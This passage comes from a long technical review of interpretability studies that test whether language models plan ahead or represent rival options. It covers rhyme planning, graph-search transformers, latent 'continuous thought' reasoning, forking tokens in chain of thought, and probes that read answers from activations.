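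Hanna and Ameisen found that a rhyme sound influences the line's ending in Qwen-3, but they found only rare signs that the model prepares for a particular word. Both of Jacopin's papers credit them with reproducing rhyme planning in Qwen-3, which makes the studies seem to agree more than they do.

Size explains some of the difference. *Planning or Improvisation?* estimates that Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times the size of the models it tests, and planning at the line break might appear somewhere in that range. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma2 9B can be steered at the line break while Llama-3.1 70B shows almost no effect there. The design or training of the Gemma models may matter, although the smaller Gemma-3 models don't use the line break either. The line-break position also differs slightly across model families, since Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge a comma and the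 following line break into one token, while Gemma keeps them separate.

Steering can also work for reasons unrelated to planning. The last token before a word has a direct path to the output, so injecting a feature there can change the word without changing any plan. The result also depends heavily on the chosen feature. In one small Qwen3 model that Jacopin tested, one injected feature raised the target word's probability 3.5-fold, while another raised it more than 30,000-fold. A weak result may reflect the choice of feature more than the model.

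Researchers could also miss a plan because of how they search for features. Lindsey and colleagues started from the finished line and traced back to what had influenced it. Jacopin had no such tool for his models, so he searched for features that make particular rhyme words more likely. This search finds features that help write a word, but could miss one that represents a rabbit more abstractly. The features he suppressed were also inactive at the position where steering worked, so he wasn't removing a plan that the model had formed. A plan spread thinly across many features would be even harder to find.

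Patching avoids these problems because it copies everything at a position, including features that nobody has identified. Its failures at the line break are therefore stronger evidence against planning there than the failures of feature steering. They don't rule out a plan spread over several tokens, because patching one position would change only part of it.

### One word, several words or a sound

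The rabbit couplet is the main evidence that a language model can represent several rhyme words at once. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" are active before the line begins, so the word the model later rejects can be decoded, and the labels don't come from a probe trained on what the model later wrote. When the favourite is suppressed, the model writes a line that suits the other candidate, which a probe's uncertainty couldn't explain.

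It is less clear whether the model compares the two words. The rhyme sound may activate every familiar word that fits, much as hearing "grab it" might bring both words to a person's mind. The model could then use one of them because it also fits the carrot, without working out how either line would go. The strength of each word's feature might serve as a score, as path strength partly does in the Sokoban network, but a single poem can't show whether the model usually chooses the word with the stronger feature.

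The result of the suppression test also has another explanation. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model still has the rhyme sound and could use it to arrive at "habit" afresh. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could suppress both words without injecting a third, leave the rhyme sound intact, and count how often "habit" returns. If it returned as often as when they suppressed only "rabbit", the original "habit" feature was probably not needed. They would also have to repeat this over many poems and record how often the model had a second candidate before any suppression.

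Most of the evidence from the open models concerns rhyme sounds. Maar and colleagues average over lines with many different endings, so their steering directions represent a family of words. Patching shows that the model will rhyme with "fear" instead of "fright", but not which word it will use. Ma and Rui's probes predict individual words, but a probe that spreads its probability over "light", "night" and "bright" may have detected only the sound. Hanna and Ameisen's rarer word features are more specific, but they appear close to the end and offer little evidence that the model considers competing words.

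A model that represents only the sound "-ight" at a line break could still end the next line with any word that has that sound, such as "light" or "fight", but it doesn't represent any of them as a separate option. Someone reading its activations at that point could predict the sound the next line will end with, but not the word.

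## Several branches held at once in path-finding puzzles

In a path-finding puzzle, researchers can list every option a model might be considering because they made the map themselves, which they can't do for the possible endings of a poem. The map is a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). The model has to find a route from a start to a goal, or work out which of two nodes it can reach from the start.

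An example puzzle uses a small graph with the arrows A → B, A → C, B → D, B → E, C → F, C → G, F → H, and J → K, which is not connected to the rest. The start is A and the goal is H.

| Steps taken | Newest nodes, working forwards from A | Route so far, working backwards from H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | H |
| 1 | B, C | F → H |
| 2 | D, E, F, G | C → F → H |
| 3 | H | A → C → F → H |

A forward search has two branches open after one step and four after two, although D, E and G are dead ends. A backward search never has more than one branch open, because only one arrow leads into each node. Both searches show that the right move from A is C, but only the forward search reaches B, the move to reject. A network could therefore solve the puzzle by real multistep reasoning without representing B.

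### Chaining back from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found a network that mostly works backwards. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on trees of 16 nodes. A tree is a graph that branches out from one root, with a single arrow into every other node. The prompt listed the arrows in random order, followed by the goal and the root, and the network had to write the path between them. The network has six layers and 1.2 million parameters, and it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

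The network couldn't write any notes, so it had to work out each move in a single pass. On the small graph, the procedure would go like this:

1. The first layer copies the source of each arrow to the position of its target, so the position for H also holds F. It also copies the goal to the last position in the prompt, where the network will write its next move.
2. In the second layer, an attention head finds the arrow that ends at H and copies its source, F, to the last position.
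3. The third layer does the same for F and adds C, and the fourth adds A.

Six layers allow the network to climb five arrows. To test this account, the researchers replaced each head's output with the output the same head produced for another tree that had the same node at that distance above the goal. If the head passes on only that node, the swap should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five arrows, the network kept close to 100 per cent of its performance.

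For longer paths, the network uses spare positions in the prompt, such as commas, as working memory. At each of these "register tokens", it starts from a different node and climbs in parallel with the main chain. It can then join pieces that overlap. In one example, the last position holds B → C → G and a register token holds A → E → B, so joining them gives a route from A to G.

A probe recovered the stored pieces with an F1 score of 92.8 per cent. Its labels were based on where each position had copied its information from, not on the path the network later wrote, so they included pieces the network never used. When the researchers replaced the register tokens' activations with those from another tree, nothing changed for goals up to four arrows away and very little changed at five, but the effect was significant for more distant goals. The network therefore stores several partial paths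 at once and uses them, somewhat as the Sokoban network extends routes from both ends. However, it prepares these pieces before it has the information that determines which ones it will need, and the experiments don't show them competing.

The competing next moves are easiest to decode from a cruder mechanism that helps when chaining isn't enough. Two heads in the last layers ignore the arrows that leave the current node. For every other arrow, they raise the score of its source and lower the score of its target. At A, this raises the scores of B and C, because each has two arrows leaving it, and lowers the scores of the dead ends. A probe for the current node's possible next moves had an F1 score of 0 after layer 4 and 98.2 per cent after layer 6. Both options can therefore be decoded just before the choice, but the mechanism only distinguishes moves that lead straight to a dead end from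 those that don't, so it doesn't show which of B and C leads to the goal.

### Sets of reachable nodes

A network can search further than one arrow per layer if it stores a list of the nodes reachable from each node and merges these lists. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, argue that their networks learned to do this on graphs where several arrows can lead into the same node.

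On the small graph, A's list might begin as A, B and C, while C's begins as C, F and G. In the next layer, A copies C's list and gains F and G, while C copies F's list and gains H. A can then copy H from C. If every merge joins the longest lists available, the distance covered doubles each time. Three merges can cover eight steps, whereas three layers of backward chaining cover three.

In simple random graphs, the goal was usually only one or two steps away, and a network trained on them did badly at longer distances. The researchers therefore generated training examples with an even spread of distances and removed patterns that would let a heuristic succeed. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples was nearly perfect on new graphs of up to 41 nodes.

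To find out how the network worked, the researchers changed individual attention weights and marked those that affected the answer. They then altered the nodes and positions in the prompt to see what information each important weight depended on, and used this to reconstruct the computation for 2,000 graphs. Merging lists could explain almost all the examples in the trained networks, but not in an untrained one. An example counted as explained if an unbroken chain of merges connected every node on the correct route to the answer. This is good evidence that the network merges lists along the correct route, but less direct evidence for the researchers' broader claim that it does so at every node, including those on branches that lead nowhere.

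The merges often didn't join the longest available lists, which may be why the network generalised poorly to longer searches. A network trained on distances of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 steps, but no more. The number of layers also limits how many steps a network can handle. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), a three-layer network was 100 per cent accurate on three-step chains, but only 46.1 per cent accurate on four-step chains and 25.1 per cent on five-step chains. It could solve a four-step chain only when the facts came in a suitable order. Writing out intermediate steps partly overcomes this limit. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees this way.

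However, Saparov and colleagues found that, for a network of fixed size, the chance that training succeeded fell to almost zero as the graphs grew. Neither using larger networks nor having them write out their steps solved the problem. All these networks were small, and the researchers accept that much larger ones might learn to search.

### Later moves in block stacking

In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of future moves inside language models rather than networks built for one puzzle. They used Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the player moves coloured blocks one at a time to turn one set of piles into another. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, to fill in one colour per step, first for the block to pick up and then for where to put it. On six-step puzzles with six blocks, the models completed 61 and 63 per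 cent of the plans. The researchers analysed 400 examples that the models got right.

At the first step, a linear probe on Llama predicted the sixth decision with 51 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was higher for nearer decisions, and accuracy on the sixth rose as that step approached. The test set had only 80 examples, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and the researchers reported the highest accuracy the probe reached.

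It is also unclear how much of the 51 per cent reflects planning. The prompt gives both the starting piles and the finished ones, and each test puzzle has only one shortest plan. A probe given only the prompt might also beat chance, for example by learning which blocks usually move last. And since the labels cover only the correct plan, the probes couldn't show whether the models had considered any other plan.

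As a causal test, Men and colleagues stopped the model from attending to the colours in all its earlier steps, then made one step visible again. Restoring the second step raised the probability of the correct sixth decision by 0.24. This shows that earlier moves matter to later ones, but not that the model planned the later ones in advance. Men and colleagues conclude that the model isn't greedy, meaning it doesn't prepare only for the next move. But a greedy model would also need to know which blocks had already moved, and the colour in the second step is part of that information.

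### A vector in place of a word

When a language model reasons in writing, it converts its last layer's activations into one word, which becomes its next input. At A, it would have to write either "B" or "C". *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, a method that skips this conversion and feeds the activations straight back as the next input. Each of these vectors, called a "continuous thought", could in principle stand partly for B and partly for C.

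Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in stages. They first trained it on ordinary written reasoning. They then replaced the first written step with a continuous thought, then the first two steps, and so on, training the model only on the text that remained. One test was ProsQA, a set of puzzles about made-up categories. Each puzzle describes a graph in words, where an arrow from one category to another means that everything in the first also belongs to the second. The model must work out which of two categories someone belongs to.

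Continuous thoughts aren't words, so the researchers read them indirectly. They made the model switch to writing after one or two thoughts and calculated the probability that it would begin with each category's name. If a name had several tokens, they multiplied the tokens' probabilities.

In one puzzle, Alex belongs to four categories, "lempus", "sterpus", "zhorpus" and "grimpus". After one thought, the model gave "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33. After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is one step from "grimpus", not from "lempus". A model that had already committed to "lempus" would not have reached "rorpus". Hao and colleagues therefore compare the process to breadth-first search and interpret the probabilities as estimates of how promising each node is. Across the test puzzles, the probability was spread over several candidates after the first thought and more concentrated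 after the second.

Like the 0.4 for a corridor in the maze, the 0.33 may only mean that the model was unsure, not that it held several branches at once. The switch to "rorpus" also doesn't show that the first thought had kept "grimpus" as an option, because the model can still attend to the whole question and could have found that branch there.

The researchers' own comparisons give another reason for doubt.

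| Version of GPT-2 | ProsQA | GSM8k (school arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer directly | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Trained to write its reasoning | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Coconut's training, with identical "pause" tokens instead of thoughts | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Coconut's training, with no thoughts at all | 95.5% | 21.6% |

A pause token is the same every time, so it can't carry a mixture of branches from one step to the next. On ProsQA, pause tokens worked almost as well as continuous thoughts, which suggests that nearly all the improvement came from the staged training. Continuous thoughts made a clearer difference on arithmetic.

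### Every reachable node in one vector

Whether GPT-2 does this is a separate question from whether a transformer can. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer can, with only two layers. They gave each node *v* its own vector u_v, of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. In their construction, the thought after *c* steps is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v, summed over every node *v* in V_c,

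where V_c is the set of nodes reachable from the start within *c* steps and |V_c| is their number. Such a sum is called a superposition. On the small graph, the first thought contains A, B and C, each with a weight of 1/√3, or about 0.58. The second contains seven nodes at 0.38, and the third contains eight, including H, at 0.35. K always has a weight of zero.

The network gets from one thought to the next in this way:

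1. The first layer stores the source and target of each arrow together.
2. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every arrow whose source it already contains and adds the targets.
3. The feed-forward step removes faint traces of other nodes and makes the weights equal again.

At the end, the network compares the two possible destinations with the last thought and picks the one with more weight. If the question is whether A leads to H or K, it answers H.

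The number of thoughts needed grows with the graph's diameter, which is the largest number of steps needed to get from any node to another it can reach. For a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes out its reasoning, the best method known needs on the order of *n*² written steps for a graph with *n* nodes. A graph with 100 nodes and a diameter of 10 would therefore take about 10 thoughts or roughly 10,000 written steps. But nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many steps, and Zhu and colleagues leave a proof to future work.

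The thought also lists the nodes reached without the routes to them, so it does not amount to a set of plans. The third thought, for example, contains H but does not record that the route went through C and F. To recover the route, the network would have to go back through the earlier thoughts and the arrows. Because the weights are equal, the construction also has no score for how promising a branch is. It searches exhaustively and identifies the goal on reaching it, which satisfies the definition of search only loosely.

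Next, the researchers trained a two-layer network from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA. It answered nearly every question correctly, while a 12-layer network that wrote out its reasoning scored 83 per cent. At the second step, arrows from unreachable nodes received an average attention score of 0.03, compared with 1.00 for arrows from the newest nodes and 1.72 for arrows on the correct route. The thoughts were also more similar to the vectors of reachable nodes than to those of other nodes.

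The training examples showed only the correct route, so the network learned to represent the other branches without labels for them. The researchers then trained another network to predict a randomly chosen node from the newest ones at each step, and it still put extra weight on the correct route. This extra weight is the closest thing to an evaluation in these experiments. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation of why training produces the mixture of branches. In a simplified two-layer transformer, the network's tendency to follow local connections stays bounded in strength, so no single branch dominates.

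### Removing the vectors

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) tests whether models need their continuous thoughts by removing them and measuring how often the answer is still right.

| Model, tested on ProsQA | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2 135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
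| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The fine-tuned models hardly relied on their thoughts. In GPT-2, the logit lens showed the final answer dominating from the start, without the intermediate steps that appeared when the model reasoned in writing. The model probably finds the answer while processing the question and then copies it through the thoughts.

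Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, reached a similar conclusion by ending the thoughts early. They tested Coconut and a related method, CODI, on GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On ProsQA, the models usually gave the same answer with no thoughts as with all six. They also trained models to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after continuous thoughts, using the same training data for all three modes. On ProsQA, Coconut's continuous thoughts gave no advantage over answering directly. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) makes a causal case for a similar conclusion in chess, crediting the trained weights rather than the thoughts.

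The models might still search while they process the question, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out, perhaps by merging lists of reachable nodes as the small transformers do. If so, the continuous thoughts are the wrong place to look for the branches. On arithmetic, where the models did need their thoughts, the researchers could decode a complete correct calculation in 65 to 93 per cent of correctly answered problems. Those thoughts held a single line of working rather than a set of alternatives, with intermediate results such as 30, 40 and then their sum, 70.

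Soft Thinking, which gives an ordinary language model an average of word vectors weighted by their probabilities as its next input, fared no better. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced these mixtures with the single most likely token in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and the internal activations barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. One token already dominated most mixtures. Their average entropy was 0.18, about the same as a 96 to 4 split between two tokens, and the alternatives were often punctuation or prepositions. Even when the researchers mixed random tokens equally in another model, Pythia-1B, its last layers converged on one. This tendency grew during training on ordinary text, which rewards a model for committing to the next word.

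Only the networks trained from scratch behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Their thoughts put most of their weight on the correct next node but a substantial share on its neighbours, and removing the thoughts cut accuracy to 13.8 per cent. The size of this drop needs careful interpretation, because guessing between ProsQA's two possible answers would score 50 per cent. These networks had learned to name an intermediate node after each thought, and without thoughts they may have named one of those nodes instead of either answer.

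Width also mattered more than depth. Among networks of about 15 million parameters, one with 2 layers and vectors of 768 numbers scored 96.0 per cent, while one with 12 layers and vectors of 320 numbers scored 72.4 per cent and gained little from its thoughts. This fits the construction, in which every node needs its own direction and a narrow vector has too few.

### Which claims survive

Mathematically, a single vector can hold every node that a search has reached, and there is reasonable evidence that small networks learn to use such vectors when researchers train them from scratch on suitable puzzles. But fine-tuned language models solve ProsQA just as well without their continuous thoughts, so the claim that they solve it by breadth-first search in those thoughts does not hold. Some of the literature still presents the search in Coconut as demonstrated, including *The Latent Space* (2026),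 a survey from the same month as both removal studies.

Even for the small networks, removing a whole thought can't show whether the rejected branches inside it matter. A network might rely on the correct node and represent the others only as a by-product of uncertainty. A more precise experiment would edit one branch at a time. On the small graph, researchers could subtract C's vector from the first thought and leave B's in place. If the network is searching, it should then fail to reach H, but it should still reach H if they subtract B's vector instead. They could also add the vector for J, a node that can't be reached from A. A searching network should follow the arrow from J and wrongly report that A leads to K.

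## Alternatives still open during written reasoning

Although a model that reasons in vectors could in principle carry several branches at once, most language models reason in ordinary text, called a chain of thought, which they write one word at a time. Researchers can measure which answers are still open partway through this text without looking inside the model. They cut the text off at a chosen word, have the model finish it many times, and count how often each final answer appears. The continuations differ because the model picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it computes.

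### One word that settles the answer

Suppose a coat costs £60 after a 20 per cent discount, and a model has to work out the original price. The correct answer is £75, because £60 is 80 per cent of £75. A tempting mistake is to add 20 per cent to £60, which gives £72. The table shows invented results from 100 continuations at each point.

| Reasoning so far | £75 | £72 | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
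| Nothing | 43 | 54 | 3 |
| "The coat costs £60 now, so" | 42 | 55 | 3 |
| "The coat costs £60 now, so we" | 41 | 56 | 3 |
| "The coat costs £60 now, so we add" | 5 | 92 | 3 |
| "The coat costs £60 now, so we divide" | 95 | 2 | 3 |

After "we", the model gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "divide" 0.4. The share for £75 at that point is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 95 = 41 per cent. More generally, the outcome distribution at position *t* is

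oₜ = Σ p(w) · oₜ,w, summed over the possible next words *w*,

where p(w) is the probability of *w* and oₜ,w is the distribution of final answers among continuations that begin with it. A word like "add" is called a forking token, because replacing it with another likely word leads to very different answers.

A readout from the activations just after "we" could reflect any of three things:

- Uncertainty: the activations indicate how unsettled the answer is.
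- Rival answers: they contain information about £75 and £72 in particular, although the model has written neither.
- Comparison: the network uses information about both answers to favour one of them.

Resampling can't establish any of these, because the alternatives may appear only in the researchers' count of the resampled outputs. The model might compute only two likely next words, and not work out where "add" leads until after writing it.

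### Forks in real responses

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* and applied it to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. At every position in a response, they selected up to ten possible next tokens, each with a probability of at least 5 per cent, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They used a second model to extract the final answers and a statistical test to look for abrupt changes in the distribution of those answers. Each response took about a million tokens to analyse, so they used only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

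One question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the model wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara". The distribution then collapsed to Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. Starting the name with "Robin" instead produced a completely different distribution.

The share of responses with an abrupt change ranged from none in a coin-flipping task to 63 per cent in a task about joining the last letters of names. Some forks came at names or numbers, but others came at apparently trivial tokens, such as an opening bracket in an arithmetic problem. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually plan what they will say to some degree, while language models may determine it as they sample each word. The fork at the bracket supports this view, since a firmly planned answer shouldn't depend on punctuation.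 However, a model that already represented both answers could also fork if a randomly sampled word favoured one.

Small movements in these curves are mostly noise. If half of all continuations would give a certain answer, a sample of 30 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for a sample of 200. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used samples of 200 on two 8-billion-parameter models. The curves became smooth except at the forks, and the remaining variation shrank with the square root of the sample size, as expected from random sampling.

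A model can be uncertain about its next word even when its answer is settled. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes a long response in which a measure of next-word uncertainty picked out ten points. Six of them came after the answer was settled, when the model was only choosing between interchangeable wordings.

Researchers can also easily overestimate how much a piece of reasoning contributed. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compared continuing from partial reasoning with starting again, using the same total number of tokens. Only 1 of 178 cases had a point in the partial reasoning whose value a fresh start couldn't match. If the share of correct answers rises along a response, the extra computation may explain the rise better than the particular text does.

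### Predicting the distribution from activations

Reading the distribution from activations would avoid most of this sampling. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tried this on the small model Llama-3.2 3B Instruct. They measured outcome distributions for ten algebra problems and trained a linear probe to predict the distribution at each position from the activations there.

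Anyone reading the text could infer some of this information. After "we add", for example, £72 is an obvious guess. The researchers therefore trained a second probe on the activations of another model, Gemma-2 2B, as it read the same text. They scored both probes by KL divergence, Σ o ln(o/q), where *o* is an answer's measured share and *q* is its predicted share, so a perfect prediction scores 0.

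| Basis of the prediction | KL loss |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 1.53 |
| Everything on the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Gemma's activations | 0.19 |
| Llama's own activations | 0.11 |

In the coat problem, the measured shares after "we" are 41, 56 and 3 per cent. A prediction of 64, 33 and 3 per cent would have a loss of 0.11, and one of 70, 27 and 3 per cent would have a loss of 0.19. Most of the improvement over the simple baselines can be obtained from the text, and Llama's own activations add a little more. That small gain might be partly because Gemma is the smaller model and represents the text less well.

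This is reasonable evidence that the activations carry information about uncertainty, but weaker evidence that they represent rival answers. The researchers tested the probes on new positions in the same questions used for training. Since the distribution hardly changes between forks, a probe could learn from neighbouring positions which answers compete in a given problem, then recognise the same stretch of text. Both probes had this advantage, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it makes the low losses less impressive.

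Zur and colleagues also tested whether steering works better while alternatives are open. In one problem, selling a book for 27.50 makes a 10 per cent profit, and the model has to find the profit or loss at 25.75. The book cost 25, so the answer is a 3 per cent profit. The model worked out the cost correctly, but then wrote that it would calculate "the loss" and answered with a 3 per cent loss.

To steer the model towards the right answer, the researchers collected 500 responses that ended with it and 500 that didn't. As in the rhyme experiments, they steered with the difference between the two groups' average activations, here applying it at a chosen position and at every token the model generated afterwards. They measured success as the increase in the share of responses with the right answer. Steering worked fairly well until the word "loss" and hardly at all afterwards. The measure of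 success can't explain this drop, because the right answer was rare after the fork, which left more room for an increase.

Across four questions, chosen because the model's answers to them varied, steering success had an average correlation of 0.64 with the target answer's unsteered probability, both on logarithmic scales. The result suggests that steering is most effective while the model could still give the target answer without it. It doesn't show that the model already represented that answer, because steering may have created the option, as it may have with the longer routes in Sokoban. After the fork, steering also had to overcome the word "loss" in the text, regardless of what the activations had represented before.

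### Predicting whether an answer is right

A probe can also predict whether an answer is correct without identifying the answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied models trained to write long chains of thought, which often propose several answers before settling on one. The researchers split each response at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had another model judge whether the answer in each section was correct, and trained a small probe to predict that judgment from the activations at the section's end.

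They measured the probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. On new questions from the same dataset, the AUC was mostly above 0.7, and it exceeded 0.9 for one model on competition mathematics. The scores were well calibrated on most datasets, so about 80 per cent of answers with a score of 0.8 were right. But the probe transferred poorly between some subjects. For one model, a probe trained on school arithmetic had an AUC of only 0.56 on logic puzzles.

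The probe could partly predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. On one set of mathematics problems, its accuracy peaked at 79 per cent and was roughly 14 points lower a tenth of the way through a section. But about 77 per cent of the answers were correct, so calling every answer correct would have scored nearly as well as the best probe. The AUC of 0.84 at the end of a section is better evidence of a real signal, because AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of correct answers.

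Zhang and colleagues then stopped the model at the first answer with a score above 0.85. This cut token use by about 24 per cent, while accuracy fell from 88.6 to 88.2 per cent. Without this rule, the model continued well past answers that its activations indicated were probably right, which suggests that it makes little use of this signal in deciding when to stop.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.787 from the first step alone and describes the signal as diagnostic, not causal. Such an early prediction may largely reflect how hard the question is. Even the later scores each concern a single proposed answer. This makes them closer to an evaluation than a measure of general uncertainty would be, but they contain no information about rival answers. Researchers have used similar probes to predict harmful outcomes.

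### Identifying the answer

Other probes identify the answer itself. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes that combine activations from many positions to predict which of four options a model would finally choose. They tested two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On fairly easy general-knowledge questions, the probes predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning. On difficult science questions, their accuracy began near chance and rose gradually.

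In some tasks, the answer can be read from the model's activations before it has written any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports AUCs of at least 0.988 in five small models for questions about anachronisms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logic problems, where written reasoning helped most. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found an early signal for decisions to call an external tool, and steering along it changed some of the decisions. In *Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, activations three quarters of the way through the reasoning predicted the model's decision no better than the text alone. Their AUC was about 0.68 at that point and rose to 0.976 at the end.

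If an answer is already readable before the written reasoning starts, the reasoning may not mention what produced that answer. Boppana and colleagues, citing earlier research, point out that written reasoning is generally an incomplete record of what influenced a choice.

These probes detect the answer the model will eventually give. The best evidence on rejected answers comes from *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* by Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), who cut responses off after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. They call an answer a mid-guess if the model gives it with high confidence at some point but later replaces it. In gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, many responses to mathematics problems contained at least one mid-guess, with an average probability of 0.69. In a typical pair of responses to the same problem, 71 per cent of the distinct mid-guesses appeared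 in both, so they were not just random errors.

The model's confidence in its final answer usually rose mostly in a single step. The largest rise from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and the rest of the text seldom changed the answer, even when the model appeared to be checking its work. Scalena and colleagues had excluded responses in which reasoning raised confidence by less than 0.5, which guaranteed a large overall rise but not a sudden one.

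The mid-guesses show that a model can favour several answers in succession, but not that it represents them at the same time. A model that kept one candidate and revised it would produce the same results. The model may also have already written a mid-guess in its reasoning, in which case forcing an answer only makes it repeat the text.

A probe that reads a rival answer directly from the activations may be detecting only the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. They took activations from Qwen3.5-4B just before it first named a wrong candidate, and before it had named the right one. One probe predicted the candidate about to appear with 96.6 per cent accuracy, against 23.4 per cent for guessing. Another predicted the final answer with only 22.1 per cent accuracy, barely above its chance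 level of 18.6 per cent. The model went on to answer correctly in all these cases, so it would have been wrong to take the first probe's prediction as the model's current preference.

In an exploratory test, the researchers replaced these activations with ones from just before the model named a different candidate. The next name changed to that candidate in 70 per cent of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent without any replacement.

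The result was reversed in Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions. The final answer was much easier to read with a probe than the next option the model would mention, even before the text had referred to any option. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed, so Han and colleagues can't say which of them caused the reversal.

### Evidence of a comparison

The activations clearly carry some information about uncertainty, and there is partial evidence that they also carry information about particular rival answers, but no experiment here shows a model comparing those answers. The closest finding comes from Boppana and colleagues, who found that a model backtracks or reconsiders almost exclusively in responses where the probe's reading also shifts a lot. If the model were weighing one answer against another, the shift should occur at the same point as the backtracking, but their results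 on this were inconsistent.

To show that the model compares answers in the coat problem, researchers would first need to decode both £75 and £72 before it had written either. Weakening £72 could make £75 more common even without a comparison, because the answers' shares must add up to 100 per cent, as Leela's move probabilities must. A more informative test would leave both answers in place and change only the score of one. Many of the correctness probes that Zhang and colleagues trained were linear, so they supply a direction along which researchers could lower the score just after the model writes £72. If the model uses that score to choose between answers, it should return to £75 more often, and a random push of the same size should not have this effect.

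## Concepts a language model holds without writing them

Researchers must already know that £75 and £72 are the candidates in the coat problem before they can look for them with a probe. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) describes a method that doesn't need such a list, called the Jacobian lens. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the current activations dispose the model to write that token, either next or later. The researchers used the lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated some tests on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and on Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

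### How the Jacobian lens works

Where the logit lens skips a model's remaining layers, the Jacobian lens replaces them with an estimate of their usual effect. Researchers build it once for each layer ℓ:

1. They run the model on ordinary text and record its activations h at each token position *t*.
2. They calculate how a very small change to each number in h would change the final layer's activations, at the same position and at every later position *t′*. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
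3. They average the tables over all positions and over 1,000 passages:
   J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.
4. To read a new activation, they multiply it by this average and pass the result through the model's output stage:
   lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)).

Here norm rescales the numbers, W_U converts them into a score for each token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens.

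The averaging removes effects that depend on the particular passage. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in three unrelated passages. A push in another direction raises it by 0.9 in the first passage but lowers it by 0.4 and 0.5 in the others. The averages are 0.4 and 0, so the lens associates only the first direction with "spider".

The lenses give different readings when a model has to work out something it doesn't write. One question had the answer "red" and required the model to identify Mars first. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments in lower layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from about a third of the way through the layers and ranked "Mars" much lower. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens recovered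 more of the concepts than either alternative, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets.

Each token has its own direction in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. They call the set of activations that a model can form by adding a small number of these directions J-space. At most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations lies in this space. Its contents are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switch to representing the next token.

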